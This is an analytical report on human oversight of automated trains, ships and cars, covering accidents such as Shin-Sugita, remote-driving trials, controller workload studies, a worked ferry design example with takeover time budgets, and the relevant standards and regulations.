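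The freeway incidents look more like a technical limit. Waymo knew about the problem with construction zones by the spring and released a correction in June, but its cars were still driving into closed lanes in November. Earlier attention to its assistants would have helped only if the cars had sent requests or if someone had been watching for cars in the wrong place. Waymo has chosen not to have its staff watch the cars continuously, which is a decision about the human role as well as about software. Watching thousands of cars would require many more people, who would face the usual difficulties of watching for a rare fault.

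## Trains and ships with nobody on board to help

Driverless metros have run for decades with nobody in the cab and only a few people in a control room. They are the best counterexample to the idea that an automated vehicle needs a person ready to take over immediately. Their designers removed most of the hazards that a driver watches for, rather than finding people who were better at watching.

### Why a metro can do without a driver

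Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep cars and most people off the track. The signalling system lets a train enter a stretch of line only if no other train is there. On many driverless lines, doors along the platform edge open only when a train is stopped behind them, so passengers can't fall or climb onto the rails. Every train also follows the same route and stops at the same places, so engineers can test almost everything a train will do on a normal day.

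The control room staff deal with what remains, such as a passenger who has collapsed, smoke in a carriage or a door that won't close. They can talk to passengers, stop trains and send someone to help. They seldom have to act within seconds, because a train that detects a fault can usually stop and the signalling holds the others back. Bainbridge recommended this arrangement for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down.

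### Osaka and Yokohama

Two accidents in Japan contradict some early accounts of driverless metros, which credited them with no reported accidents. In October 1993, an automated train in Osaka malfunctioned and injured more than 200 people, according to Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers*. The train hit the buffer at Suminoe Park station.

The second accident happened on 1 June 2019 at Shin-Sugita, a terminus in Yokohama. A five-car train was due to leave the station but set off backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring 17 of the 25 passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the reversal to a broken cable that had carried the direction signal to the motors. The manufacturer had not protected the cable properly, and vibration had rubbed it against a steel edge until it broke.

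With no signal from the cable, the motor controller used the last direction in its memory, which was towards the buffer. The station equipment took the train's direction from a different wire, which correctly showed that the train had received the command to change direction. The equipment therefore registered everything as normal. Nothing on the train or the track checked which way the train was actually moving.

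Three people were monitoring and controlling the line. According to Myanmar Digital News, they noticed nothing until the collision set off an emergency stop, after the train had travelled about 25 metres. They had very little time to act, so this may not be another case of people failing as monitors, although it looks like one. If the train accelerated at one metre per second squared, which is ordinary for a metro, it covered the 25 metres in about seven seconds. In that time, someone in the control room had to notice one train among several, believe what they saw and stop it.

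According to grape Japan, the railway journalist Kiyoshi Umehara argued that a driver would have immediately noticed that something was wrong and stopped the train. This is plausible, because a driver would have felt the train move the wrong way and had a brake within reach. But a device that detects reverse movement could have braked even sooner, and nobody would have had to stay alert through the 30 years in which the line had no accident. The crash is therefore a better argument for such a device than for a driver on every train.

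The line reopened with drivers, slower departures and about 60% of its usual trains. The operating company said it had found no problem in the operating system, but the investigators later disagreed. They thought the operator, the train manufacturer and the device manufacturer had probably not done enough to agree on the specifications or look for hazards before the design began. Each company could have understood its own equipment and still missed what would happen when the cable broke.

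These two accidents disprove the claim of a perfect record, but they don't show that driverless metros are more dangerous than metros with drivers. Showing that would require comparing injuries per passenger journey on lines of similar age and design.

### Singapore puts staff back on trains

Singapore returned staff to driverless trains in 2018, more to improve reliability and recover from faults faster than to prevent collisions. A train that stops safely in a tunnel still blocks every train behind it, and the control room may be unable to clear the fault remotely.

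Suppose trains run every two minutes and one stalls between stations. If a member of staff needs 20 minutes to reach it on foot and restart it, about ten trains will be due at the same spot before it moves, compared with two if someone aboard can start driving it by hand after four minutes. The collision risk may be the same in both cases, but passengers wait much longer in the first.

The person aboard has to be nearby, know how to drive the train and know which faults they can fix. Unlike a driver, they do not have to watch the track for hours in case the automation misses something. An operator can also limit them to the trains or times when a delay would do most harm. But the line then saves less on wages, and that saving was part of the reason for automating it.

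### A stopped train on an open line

Main-line railways have level crossings, fallen trees, open platforms, long distances between stations and different kinds of train on the same track. A train at GoA4, the grade of automation with no staff aboard, therefore has more reasons to stop and is further from help.

Suppose a regional train stops between two villages because its forward sensors no longer give a reliable picture. The signalling keeps other trains away, so there is no immediate danger of a collision. The train sends an alarm to a remote operator, who may have been doing something else. *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, by Naumann and Dreßler of the German Aerospace Center, proposes giving operators other useful railway work until a train needs them, to spare them the monotony of watching automation that works well.

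When a driverless train stops unexpectedly, a remote operator has to find out what is wrong. The train can transmit the state of its main systems and a list of failures, but the operator also needs to know whether something is on the track. If the cameras failed, the operator may be looking at the same poor picture that stopped the train. Meanwhile, the traffic controller responsible for that stretch of line will probably call the train to ask why it is not moving, and with no driver aboard, the call has to reach someone else.

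If the picture is good enough, the operator drives the train by remote control to the next station or depot, where local staff can take over. *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (Funke, Haber and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work for Europe's Rail, a research partnership between the European Union and the rail industry. One person might supervise several automated trains, but a remote driver controls only one. When a train needs remote driving, the supervisor therefore has to either hand the other trains to a colleague and drive it, or pass the stopped train to a separate remote driver and explain the situation.

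If the radio link fails while the train is moving, the emergency brake stops it automatically. This rule is sensible because a remote driver who has lost the link can't brake, but it can leave a train stationary with nobody able to drive it remotely. A regional power cut that disables the mobile network could both stop the trains and rule out remote driving as a fallback.

At that point, a technician has to travel to the train. Naumann and Dreßler warn of considerable delays if nobody qualified is nearby. A technician 50 kilometres away by road might need an hour to get there, and then has to walk along the track to the train, find the fault and repair it. On a line with four trains an hour in each direction, that is long enough to delay eight or more trains. Passengers may also lose patience and climb down onto the track, and the traffic controller then has to stop trains on the neighbouring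 line too.

Naumann and Dreßler conclude that GoA4 on main lines seems suited at first to short trips, such as moving an empty train from where it is parked to its first station. For longer journeys, they have studied GoA3, in which one attendant stays aboard and, with extra training, could drive the train from a tablet if the automation failed. They tested the tablet on a model railway, a test track and a public line, with people using it in the cab, among the passengers, beside the track and in a control room. They found it workable, especially with staff on the train.

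### Freight trains

Remote driving is even more important for freight, since a broken-down freight train carries no passengers but can block a main line for just as long as a passenger train. Funke and colleagues want developers to build the remote fallback alongside the automation so that both are ready together, rather than add a remote operator once trials have shown what the software can't do.

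Driving a freight train remotely is hard. A train several hundred metres long can break a coupling if the locomotive pulls too sharply. The air brakes take effect along the train with a delay, and their release time depends on the train's length, load and settings. Liquid in tank wagons can surge forward when the train slows. A driver in the cab feels some of this through the seat, but a remote driver has to rely on instruments.

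Those instruments may provide little information. Freight trains today often have no continuous data cable, so data on the state of a wagon near the back can't reach the locomotive. Some locomotives are more than 40 years old and have no standard connection through which a computer could control the brakes. Low speed makes the task easier, and the remote driver only has to reach the next depot. But this kind of fallback requires a lot of new equipment that trains will hardly ever use.

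### Two drivers for one train

The Dutch passenger railway NS and the train manufacturer CAF have tried remote driving with real trains for shunting, which means moving empty trains between platforms, sidings and depots. The trials included some stretches of main line. Remote driving made commercial sense for NS because shunting drivers spend much of their time waiting or travelling to the next train, and drivers are scarce.

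The trial looked technically promising because the cameras worked and the delay on the link was acceptable. But a second driver still had to be on the train, so the railway needed two people for a job that one had done before. Funke and colleagues call this commercially unviable.

The second driver was needed partly because the remote driver's desk had no connection to the radio system that traffic controllers use to call trains. Controllers expect an answer when they call, and they may also send an emergency alert to every train in an area. Only the person in the cab could respond. The remote driver also couldn't prepare the train for departure, and the trial included only limited tests of coupling and uncoupling.

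These were deliberate limits on an experiment, but they show how easily a project can treat a job as only its most visible part. The engineers had reproduced driving, but the train still needed a person on board for the driver's other duties. Funke and colleagues now propose a smaller first product, in which someone drives the train remotely from one place to another with nobody in the cab, and local staff still prepare and couple it. They list safe voice communication among its minimum requirements.

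Trams in a depot are an easier case. They move slowly, carry no passengers and have staff within walking distance, so a stopped tram is a small problem. At the Holtet depot in Oslo, another team in the same programme switched on trams remotely, checked their cameras and drove them from a control centre. All the team's test procedures succeeded, and it reported productivity gains.

### More work for the people who direct the trains

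Automating a train also changes the work of people who were never aboard. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Utrecht with 13 traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven drivers. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, while network controllers reroute, reschedule or cancel trains. The simulated trains ran at GoA2, with a driver watching from the cab, so the results apply only indirectly to trains with nobody aboard.

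Over seven days, teams worked on the busy line past Schiphol airport. In the morning, they handled one session with late trains and another in which police held a train at the airport and a set of points failed. In the afternoon, they handled the same two situations with automated trains. After each session, they rated their workload from 1 to 7:

| Situation | Role | Current trains | Automated trains |
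|---|---|---|---|
| Late trains | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Late trains | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Late trains | Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Drivers | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The increase in workload was statistically significant with late trains but not in the disruption. With so few participants, automation may still have made a difference in the disruption. The order of the sessions should have made the afternoon easier, because participants already knew the situations and said that this helped. Workload rose anyway, which makes the result somewhat stronger.

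The simulation had other weaknesses. Only five of the traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area. The software had bugs, some ratings were missing, and technical interruptions left no usable data on how well people performed. The simulator also couldn't reproduce a serious incident.

The extra work came from the way delays are handled. When a Dutch train is late today, the traffic controller adjusts when its route will be set and leaves the timetable alone. An automated train follows the planned times, so the network controllers had to change the timetable itself. The task had moved from traffic controllers to network controllers before anyone had revised their procedures. Both groups found the system unacceptable for real operations in its current form.

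Dressler and colleagues put the technology at TRL 5 and guessed that its human readiness was about level 3, since no controllers had taken part before. On the draft matrix from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a lag of two levels at this stage means high risk. The Trondheim ferry had the same lag, but in the railway project the researchers found it while the controllers' software was still in development and fairly easy to change.

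The same group surveyed 519 passengers in Europe. Most accepted trains at GoA2 and GoA3, but acceptance was significantly lower for GoA4, which removes the last member of staff. That person is also the one best placed to help when a train breaks down. Passengers were worried about having no staff aboard, as well as about safety, reliability and cyberattacks. Naumann and Dreßler have a similar worry, though they approach it differently. A survey of opinions is a poor guide to who would board such a train, since many people ride driverless metros without much thought.

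### What an operator ashore misses

An officer on a ship's bridge can feel the hull slow down in shallow water, hear an engine change pitch and look out of any window, while an operator ashore has only what the cameras and sensors pick up. At night, though, cameras and radar can do better than the eye.

The harder problem is responding after a long quiet period. In the SEAMLESS research project, shore crews normally see only the most important information so that they can follow several ships. If one ship has difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* explains that if several ships have difficulty, another crew takes over some of them. This resembles the on-call operator for trains and spares crews hours of staring at a full set of instruments.

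But when the screens change, the crew has to work out what is happening on a ship it has followed only in outline. A second crew starts out knowing even less. The plan also depends on a second crew being free, which is doubtful if a storm or faulty software update affects every ship at once, as the blackout affected San Francisco's robotaxis.

A simplified display also depends on the ship detecting its own problems. Developers of one Norwegian control centre are working on "traffic light" displays that require little attention. At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment would have shown green, because it had received the signal it expected, though from the wrong wire. An operator who sees a green light has no reason to open the detailed view that might show the fault.

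### Yara Birkeland and its crew

The Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, has always had a crew on board, although Kongsberg, which supplies its technology, says it can navigate by itself or by remote control without one. The law required people on the bridge at all times, and people supervised the ship's first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023. Kongsberg reported that the crew had fallen from five at the launch to three, and was due to fall to two when the technician moved ashore.

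Yara Birkeland now has the onshore control centre it lacked at the start of 2021. The centre, in Horten, also monitors Marit and Therese, two electric cargo ships that cross the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. Its staff can send engineers aboard and, if necessary, control the ships remotely.

The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore. An executive at Kongsberg Maritime said that chief engineers already spend much of their time monitoring control systems, and that one person ashore could now do this for three ships. This is a sensible start because the job changes less than a navigator's would, and many engine faults develop slowly enough to give someone time to think. However, it leaves fewer people aboard to make repairs.

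The company expected full approval in 2024, but it took longer. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the centre's operator, Massterly, received approval to supervise one ship from shore in July 2025 and two in October. In February 2026, it began a trial with all three.

During the first shift of that trial, the technician Kenneth Vestly worked with bridge crews who were still aboard. He said the tools helped, but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial is therefore weak evidence about supervising three empty ships. A crew member can look at a pump, describe a smell or say that an alarm is false, and a shore engineer will lose this help when the crew leaves. The account of the trial also includes no measurements of Vestly's workload or how quickly he noticed faults.

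Yara Birkeland therefore still had a bridge crew in early 2026, about four years after its christening. In July 2026, Marit was awaiting final approval and had two people aboard who could take control if necessary. Reducing the crew slowly lets the operators learn at each step which tasks still need someone aboard, but they have not yet tested any of these three ships without a crew, which is how the ships were built to run.

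### A ship that does sail empty

Reach Remote 1 is an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that inspects the seabed and carries an underwater robot. From April 2025, a support vessel followed it so that people could watch it work, much as a safety driver monitors a test car. In October, the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to sail without this escort, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). It then left for a gas field off Norway to continue a job for Shell.

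Reach Subsea's chief operating officer claimed that the vessel's safety and situational awareness were as good as a crewed ship's or better, and cited the permit as confirmation. The permit shows that the authority was satisfied after six months of escorted work and extensive risk assessments, but it does not measure what operators notice. The company was still working towards full certification.

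Reach Remote 1 also differs from the ship that shipowners were promised, because people still monitor and control it from shore. The vessel cuts crew by 75%, according to Krogness, largely because it replaces a much bigger ship. Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at SINTEF, says cargo ships would have to become more independent so that one crew could oversee several of them. That would bring back the problem of operators who have only a rough idea of what a ship has been doing.

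Kongsberg Maritime reported that seagulls nested on the vessel's satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection, a hazard few analysts would have listed. On a crewed ship, someone would have moved the nest. Such problems have not prevented long voyages. A second vessel, Reach Remote 2, began work off Australia in December 2025 and later completed a 26-day remote operation.

### How long each can wait

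How long a vehicle can wait for help depends on what happens to it when it stops. A train stays on its rails, and the signalling keeps other trains away. It can safely stand there for an hour or more if the passengers have air, light and a reason to stay inside, and the wait mainly delays other passengers. On a hot day with no power, those on board may have much less time.

A car can stop within seconds, but its safety then depends on where it has stopped. It can stay at the kerb all night. If it stops in a motorway lane, a driver approaching at 100 km/h who first sees it from 150 metres away has a little over five seconds to react. The danger of a crash is lower at a city junction, but the car may block an ambulance.

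A ship without power keeps moving. If wind and current carry it sideways at one knot, or about half a metre per second, it will reach rocks one nautical mile away in an hour and a channel edge 100 metres away in just over three minutes. Ship's masters estimated that they needed about three minutes, on average, to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, which would leave almost no time to act in the channel. A ship far out at sea may have plenty of room to drift, but a repair boat travelling at 20 knots needs more than five hours to cover 200 kilometres.

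The differences between trains and ships affect which human roles can work. An on-call operator who needs several minutes to understand the situation is acceptable for a train that has already stopped, provided a technician is within reach. The same operator would be too slow for a ship in a narrow channel, which needs someone already monitoring it, a second source of power, or an anchor it can drop automatically.

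## Methods for settling the human role early

Whether a remote operator can respond in time depends largely on speeds, distances and stopping times, which a design team can work out before it builds anything. In an invented example, a city plans to run three small electric ferries across a 300-metre harbour, with no crew aboard and one operator ashore. The ferries travel at 2 metres per second and dock at a busy quay shared with tour boats and kayaks.

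### From a concept to a list of scenarios

The team starts with a concept of operations, which describes the service, who watches the ferries and from where. ISO 11064, the international standard for designing control centres, places this in a phase called clarification, followed by analysis, conceptual design, detailed design and construction, and finally operation with feedback. The standard also gives detailed guidance on room layout, workstations and displays, but its main value at this stage is the sequence, because a team that follows it has to describe the operator's job before choosing the screens.

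Next, the team drafts the operational envelope. The automation handles wind up to a set limit, and the service closes in fog. If the radio link fails, the ferry stops and holds its position. A forward laser scanner measures the distance to objects ahead. If it fails, the ferry continues with radar and cameras while the operator judges whether that is safe. The team lets the ferry continue because a needless stop would block the quay.

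The envelope now assigns the responsibility, but nobody knows yet whether the operator can handle it. The team needs scenarios to test this. Reviewers of control rooms in Norway's oil industry take most of their scenarios from the safety regulator's list of defined hazards and accidents. Hoem (2022) points out in the doctoral thesis *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* that shipping has no such list. The ferry team therefore has to collect its own scenarios from harbour incident reports and from people who work on the water. In one scenario, the scanner fails when the ferry is 60 metres from a tour boat loading at the quay.

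### The operator's tasks and the time for them

A task analysis of this scenario lists what the operator has to do: notice the alarm, open the view from the right ferry, see which sensor has failed, find the tour boat and any kayaks, and decide whether to continue or stop. *Competences for MASS ROC Operators*, a study published by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), takes the same approach on a larger scale. It models the tasks in a future remote operations centre, including the information and resources each one requires, and then derives the skills that staff will need.

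For the ferry, the analysis quickly reveals a fault. The map on the operator's screen shows only objects the scanner has detected, so when the scanner fails, the map shows empty water. The team adds a radar picture that does not depend on the scanner and makes the map turn grey when its data is missing. At this stage, the changes take a few days of design work.

The team can now set a time budget. The ferry will cover the 60 metres in 30 seconds, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so it has to begin braking within 25 seconds of the failure. The team expects the ferry and the operator together to need 20 seconds, which leaves a five-second margin. The team writes the 25-second limit into the ferry's requirements.

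### Talking through the failure

Before testing anyone, the team can review the scenario around a table. The Norwegian oil and gas industry developed a method for this called CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability). Reviewers first compare the control centre with checklists of good practice. A group of operators, designers and specialists then works through critical scenarios step by step. Johnsen and Aminoff explain that the checklists cover work as people imagine it, whereas the group uses the scenarios to explore how people actually do it. The group records the weak points it finds and draws up an action plan.

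For the scanner failure, the group would draw a diagram with a row for each participant (the ferry's software, the operator, the tour boat's skipper and the passengers) and plot events along a timeline. At each event, they would ask what the operator knows and what else the operator is doing. Someone who has worked in a harbour might point out that the skipper will radio as soon as the ferry behaves oddly. The operator would then have to answer the call while studying the radar picture, which the time budget had not allowed for.

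Hoem adapted the scenario part of CRIOP into a human-centred risk assessment for ships that people control from shore. An earlier literature review by Hoem had found eight papers on risk methods for such ships, none of which examined the risks from the operator's point of view. The adapted method uses prompts such as "available time" and "goal conflicts" in place of the full checklists, so a team can use it while the screens are still a rough prototype. It treats the operator as someone who can prevent accidents as well as cause them. The method is meant to improve a design and does not calculate whether the ship is safe enough.

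Hoem tried the method on an early prototype of the control screens for an autonomous passenger ferry. Twelve people, including the four-person design and engineering team, worked through one scenario in an online workshop. In the scenario, the simulated ferry sends the operator a request for help and control has to be transferred. The participants listed many possible hazards and weak points, and they found the analysis plausible.

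The trial shows that a group can use the method on an unfinished design, but it is weak evidence that the method finds the problems that matter. No end users took part, although involving them is one of the main advantages claimed for the method. No second group reviewed the same screens without the method, so we can't tell how many of the hazards any 12 well-informed people would have found. Hoem considers the method's validity high because the oil industry values CRIOP, but that reputation doesn't show how well the method works for ships. According to the thesis, the checklists still need updating for navigation and for ships whose level of automation changes during a voyage.

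Hoem also warns that the method may miss failures of single components, and recommends combining it with a more systematic analysis of the whole system. The ferry team should therefore ask its engineers what makes a scanner fail, and it needs a separate test of reaction times.

### Testing with representative operators

The team recruits 12 qualified boat navigators who have had no part in the project. Each supervises three simulated ferries and answers passengers' calls. The scanner fails without warning after 40 quiet minutes.

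| Step | Planned | Typical operator | Slowest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry detects the failure | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Alarm reaches the control room | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator notices and opens the right view | 4 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| Operator works out what is ahead | 10 s | 11 s | 19 s |
| Operator decides and sends a command | 3 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Total | 20 s | 22 s | 34 s |

The typical operator passes with three seconds to spare, but three of the 12 take more than 25 seconds. The slowest sends the command four seconds after the ferry would have hit the tour boat.

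Halving the speed over the last 100 metres would give even the slowest operator plenty of time to start braking. The ferry would then take 60 seconds to cover the 60 metres and need only 2.5 metres to stop, so braking could begin as late as 57.5 seconds after the failure. The crossing would take 50 seconds longer, an increase of a third.

The team could also train operators to stop the ferry as soon as they hear the alarm and think afterwards, which would be much faster. But if the right response is always to stop, it requires no judgement, and the ferry can do it without the operator. If the ferry brakes as soon as it detects the failure, it travels 4 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, and stops 46 metres from the tour boat. Automatic braking also works at shorter distances. If the scanner failed 20 metres away, braking would have to begin within five seconds. The ferry could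 do that, but an operator would have only two seconds left after the alarm arrived. Within the last 14 metres, the ferry would already have to be moving more slowly, as it normally would when docking.

The team chooses automatic braking, which applies the reasoning behind the cliff-edge principle to a single task. The operator still has to decide whether to bring the stopped ferry in with radar and cameras, wait, or send a boat. Suppose each decision takes two minutes, and a stopped ferry must clear the approach within five so that tour boats can leave. The operator can handle one ferry in time. But if heavy rain disables all three scanners at once, the last ferry does not move for six minutes. The team could put a second operator on call or close the service in heavy rain, but it would probably have missed the problem if it had tested one ferry at a time.

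Even if all 12 navigators pass when the team repeats the test with the new design, the team can't confidently rule out a true failure rate of 22%, because at that rate all 12 would still pass about one time in 20. To support a claim that operators fail no more than 1% of the time, the team would need about 300 trials without a failure. Few projects can run that many trials for every scenario, which is another reason to give operators tasks that allow them minutes to respond, and to be suspicious of a safety case that relies on 99% success within seconds.

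### Readiness levels as milestones

The human readiness levels can turn these steps into conditions for moving on. Johnsen and Aminoff have matched the levels to the phases of ISO 11064 and to CRIOP. Applied to the invented ferry, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Work on the ferry | ISO 11064 phase | Human readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations, envelope, scenarios | Clarification | 1–2 |
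| Task analysis, function allocation, time budget | Clarification | 3 |
| Mock-ups, updated task analysis, test plan | Analysis | 4 |
| Working prototype, tests with users | Conceptual design | 5 |
| Complete procedures, realistic simulation | Detailed design and construction | 6 |
| Tests and approval with the finished ferry | Detailed design and construction | 7–8 |
| Passenger service with regular evaluation | Operation and feedback | 9 |

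ISO 11064 lists the work, CRIOP is a way to check it, and the readiness levels show what a team should have documented at each stage. None of them contains the ferry's 25-second limit, which the team had to calculate from its own vessel and harbour.

Level 3 is the natural point for a firm rule, because if the city withholds the order for sensors and radio equipment until the team reaches level 3, the time budget can still affect what the team buys. The rule would also have to require each finding to appear in the ferry's specifications, a step that was missing at milliAmpere2. Johnsen and Aminoff developed the scheme from experience and existing standards, and they have not tested whether projects that follow it do better.

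### ATO-Cargo

The freight project ATO-Cargo shows how this can work with several companies. It began in 2021, runs until 2027, and aims to test automated and remotely driven freight trains for a year on the Betuwe line between Rotterdam and Zevenaar. The German company DB Cargo leads it, and the partners include the Dutch track manager ProRail, the train technology supplier Hitachi and a supplier of remote driving equipment. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is responsible for human factors and has a budget of €1.3 million for its part. Niels Brandenburger, who leads DLR's work, and two colleagues describe the project in a presentation.

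In *Human Factors Contributions Along System Development Phases*, Brandenburger, Petersen and Quante report that the specialists matched their work to the development process that European railways already use for safety and reliability. They analysed tasks, wrote operating procedures for every situation in which someone drives the train remotely, and listed hazards that involve people. They also wrote human factors requirements for the tender, the document on which suppliers base their bids, because the winning supplier has to meet those requirements but can ignore advice that arrives later.

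In two online studies, train drivers, developers and human factors specialists tried clickable versions of the screens. They dealt with faults and practised handing a train over from the fleet supervisor to a remote driver. They commented on the order of actions, the chain of communication, and the number and arrangement of screens. The researchers have also been building a simulation in which railway staff can compare procedures, such as rules on whether control may change hands while a train is moving.

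This doesn't remove the uncertainty about a job that doesn't exist yet, because the control room depends on procedures for driverless trains, and those may change. The researchers therefore keep several prototypes at different levels of detail, so that they can revise a procedure cheaply before anyone rebuilds a workstation. This is a practical response to the argument for waiting, since the team can study the operator's job early without settling every part of it.

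The main lesson Brandenburger and colleagues draw is that contracts should make someone at each partner responsible for human factors, and that the partners should agree in advance which human factors activities are required. This would address the divided responsibility that Swedish car developers described. But Brandenburger and colleagues were the project's own specialists, and they give no results for safety, cost or operators' performance.

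The year-long trial is meant to cover about 50 situations, some involving faults, and DLR has prepared a method for evaluating the human factors. A safety driver will be in the cab throughout. As in the trial with Yara Birkeland's shore engineer, help from someone aboard could make the remote job look easier than it is, so the evaluation should record every time the safety driver helps, even if only by speaking.

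### Rules that could force earlier work

A city can make human factors a condition of its own contract. Several wider rules also bear on the operator's role, but they differ greatly in force and reach:

| Rule | Date | Legal force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code for autonomous ships | In effect since July 2026 | Voluntary; IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 | Larger cargo ships, not passenger ferries |
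| US defence act for 2025 | December 2024 | Places duties on the Department of Defense | Major defence programmes |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Binding | Not directly cars, trains, drones or marine equipment |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 | Binding in countries that apply it | Level 3 lane keeping in cars |
| UN Regulation 171 | In force since September 2024 | Binding in countries that apply it | Level 2 driver assistance |

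The IMO code comes closest to the method in the ferry example. A developer should submit a summary of how tasks are divided between people and systems in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, detailed enough for the authority to evaluate the operators' workload. The summary is due at the preliminary design stage and again at final approval. Remote operators should take part in realistic validation before the ship gets its certificates. If a control centre approved for one ship is to add a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

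The code is less helpful on how much time operators need to take over. IMO states that they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but gives no number and no method for finding one. It also states that crew and remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" from the automation. Without evidence from tests, that sentence turns the assumption that people can monitor automation into a duty for the operator. The approval steps may also run at the same time, so a developer could write the task summary while its engineers are finishing the ship.

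The draft code had a separate chapter on the human element. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), co-sponsored by three other governments and three maritime organisations, would have rewritten and reorganised it. The adopted code has no chapter of that name and deals with operators under headings such as human oversight, system design, alerts and staffing. A developer therefore has to gather the requirements from several places, though they are not necessarily weaker. IMO plans an experience-gathering period before the code becomes mandatory, which would be a good time to collect measured takeover times.

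In the United States, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lobbied for several years to bring readiness levels into defence law. According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the resulting law requires the Department of Defense to review whether it can use the human readiness standard in its procedures, and to report the human readiness of all major development and acquisition programmes. As HFES describes it, the department must report levels but does not have to reach any particular one. A low score could embarrass the people running a programme and prompt questions from Congress, but would not by itself stop the work. The law also has no direct effect on civilian ferries or cars.

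The EU AI Act has the strongest general wording on human oversight. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. These requirements do not apply directly to AI in cars, trains, drones and marine equipment, which the Act leaves to the approval laws for each sector. Instead, the European Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under those laws. The timetable may also change, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

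Johnsen and Aminoff suggest that autonomous ferries may qualify as high-risk because they are part of the transport infrastructure. This is uncertain because the Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but does not mention shipping, and a ferry's navigation equipment may come under the separate rules for marine equipment.

The UN rules for cars are narrower but more concrete. Under Regulation 157, a level 3 car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car must stop itself, normally after waiting at least ten seconds. Manufacturers need approval before they can sell the system, so they must deal with the takeover during development. Regulation 171 requires level 2 cars to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and to warn those who aren't. The United States does not take part in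 the agreement behind these regulations.

A time limit of this kind is easy to test, but people may apply it without thinking. A general ten-second rule would have been useless for the invented ferry, since the slowest navigator needed 31 seconds after the alarm. The UN forum for vehicle regulations has also been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving, planned for adoption in 2026, that relies more on the manufacturer's own safety case. This approach suits unusual vehicles better, but regulators will have to examine the safety case's assumptions about people instead of checking a number.

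### Does early work pay off?

The evidence for these methods comes from case studies. Hoem's trial produced a list of hazards, ATO-Cargo has produced procedures and requirements, and the assessment of milliAmpere2 found gaps in documentation. None had a comparison project, and none measured accidents prevented or money saved. The Norwegian studies are also closely connected, because Johnsen led the development of CRIOP, co-supervised Hoem's thesis and co-wrote the readiness assessment.

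Johnsen and Aminoff cite research that found poor design to be a root cause of 50% to 80% of accidents. Even if this range is accurate, it doesn't show how many accidents early work would prevent. If poor design contributed to 60 out of 100 accidents, and early reviews corrected the relevant fault in a third of these, the reviews would prevent at most 20 accidents, and probably fewer, because some would have happened anyway for other reasons. Such round percentages also call for caution. Hoem discusses the similar claim that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea, and cites a 2021 analysis in which Wróbel calls it a poorly documented myth.

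Comparing projects would be difficult because those that start human factors work early probably also have more money, more experienced managers and stricter customers, any of which could explain a better result. A smaller experiment would be more feasible, with several teams receiving the same brief for a ferry control room and half of them, chosen at random, reviewing critical scenarios with operators before selecting sensors. New operators would then try all the designs without knowing which teams had done the reviews. The researchers could count missed hazards, measure takeover times and estimate the cost of correcting each design.

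Until someone does this, a project can at least calculate when early work would pay for itself. Suppose the ferry team's analysis and simulator tests cost €150,000, and discovering the problem after launch would cost €1.5 million for new equipment, another approval and a lost summer season. The early work breaks even if it lowers the chance of that outcome by ten percentage points, leaving aside any injuries it prevents. In the example, a quarter of the operators would have failed in a plausible emergency, so a ten-point reduction seems a modest goal. For a slow vehicle in an empty yard, where a failure causes an hour's delay, the same spending might be hard to justify.

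### When the method becomes paperwork

A ferry team could follow every step above without learning anything. It could write the task analysis after choosing the equipment, assume that operators need ten seconds, run one uncritical workshop and record level 3 as complete. The design expert who said that a poor system can comply with the guidelines made much the same point. More formal rules increase this risk, because the people who complete the documents may not be those who design the vessel. The IMO code's approval table alone lists eight groups of documents.

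A document that defines the operator's role is useful only if a test can contradict it. Almost no trial could disprove "The operator maintains situation awareness." But when a team tested "The operator identifies the obstacle and sends a command within 22 seconds of the alarm," three of 12 navigators failed to do so, and the team had to change the ferry.

A project manager with a launch date has an incentive to accept an average of 22 seconds and dismiss the slowest times as bad luck. The city could therefore have someone outside the project choose the scenarios, keep them secret from the participants and report every individual time. It could also make part of the payment depend on passing the test. If the operating company later wants to add a fourth ferry without hiring anyone, it should have to repeat the test with four.
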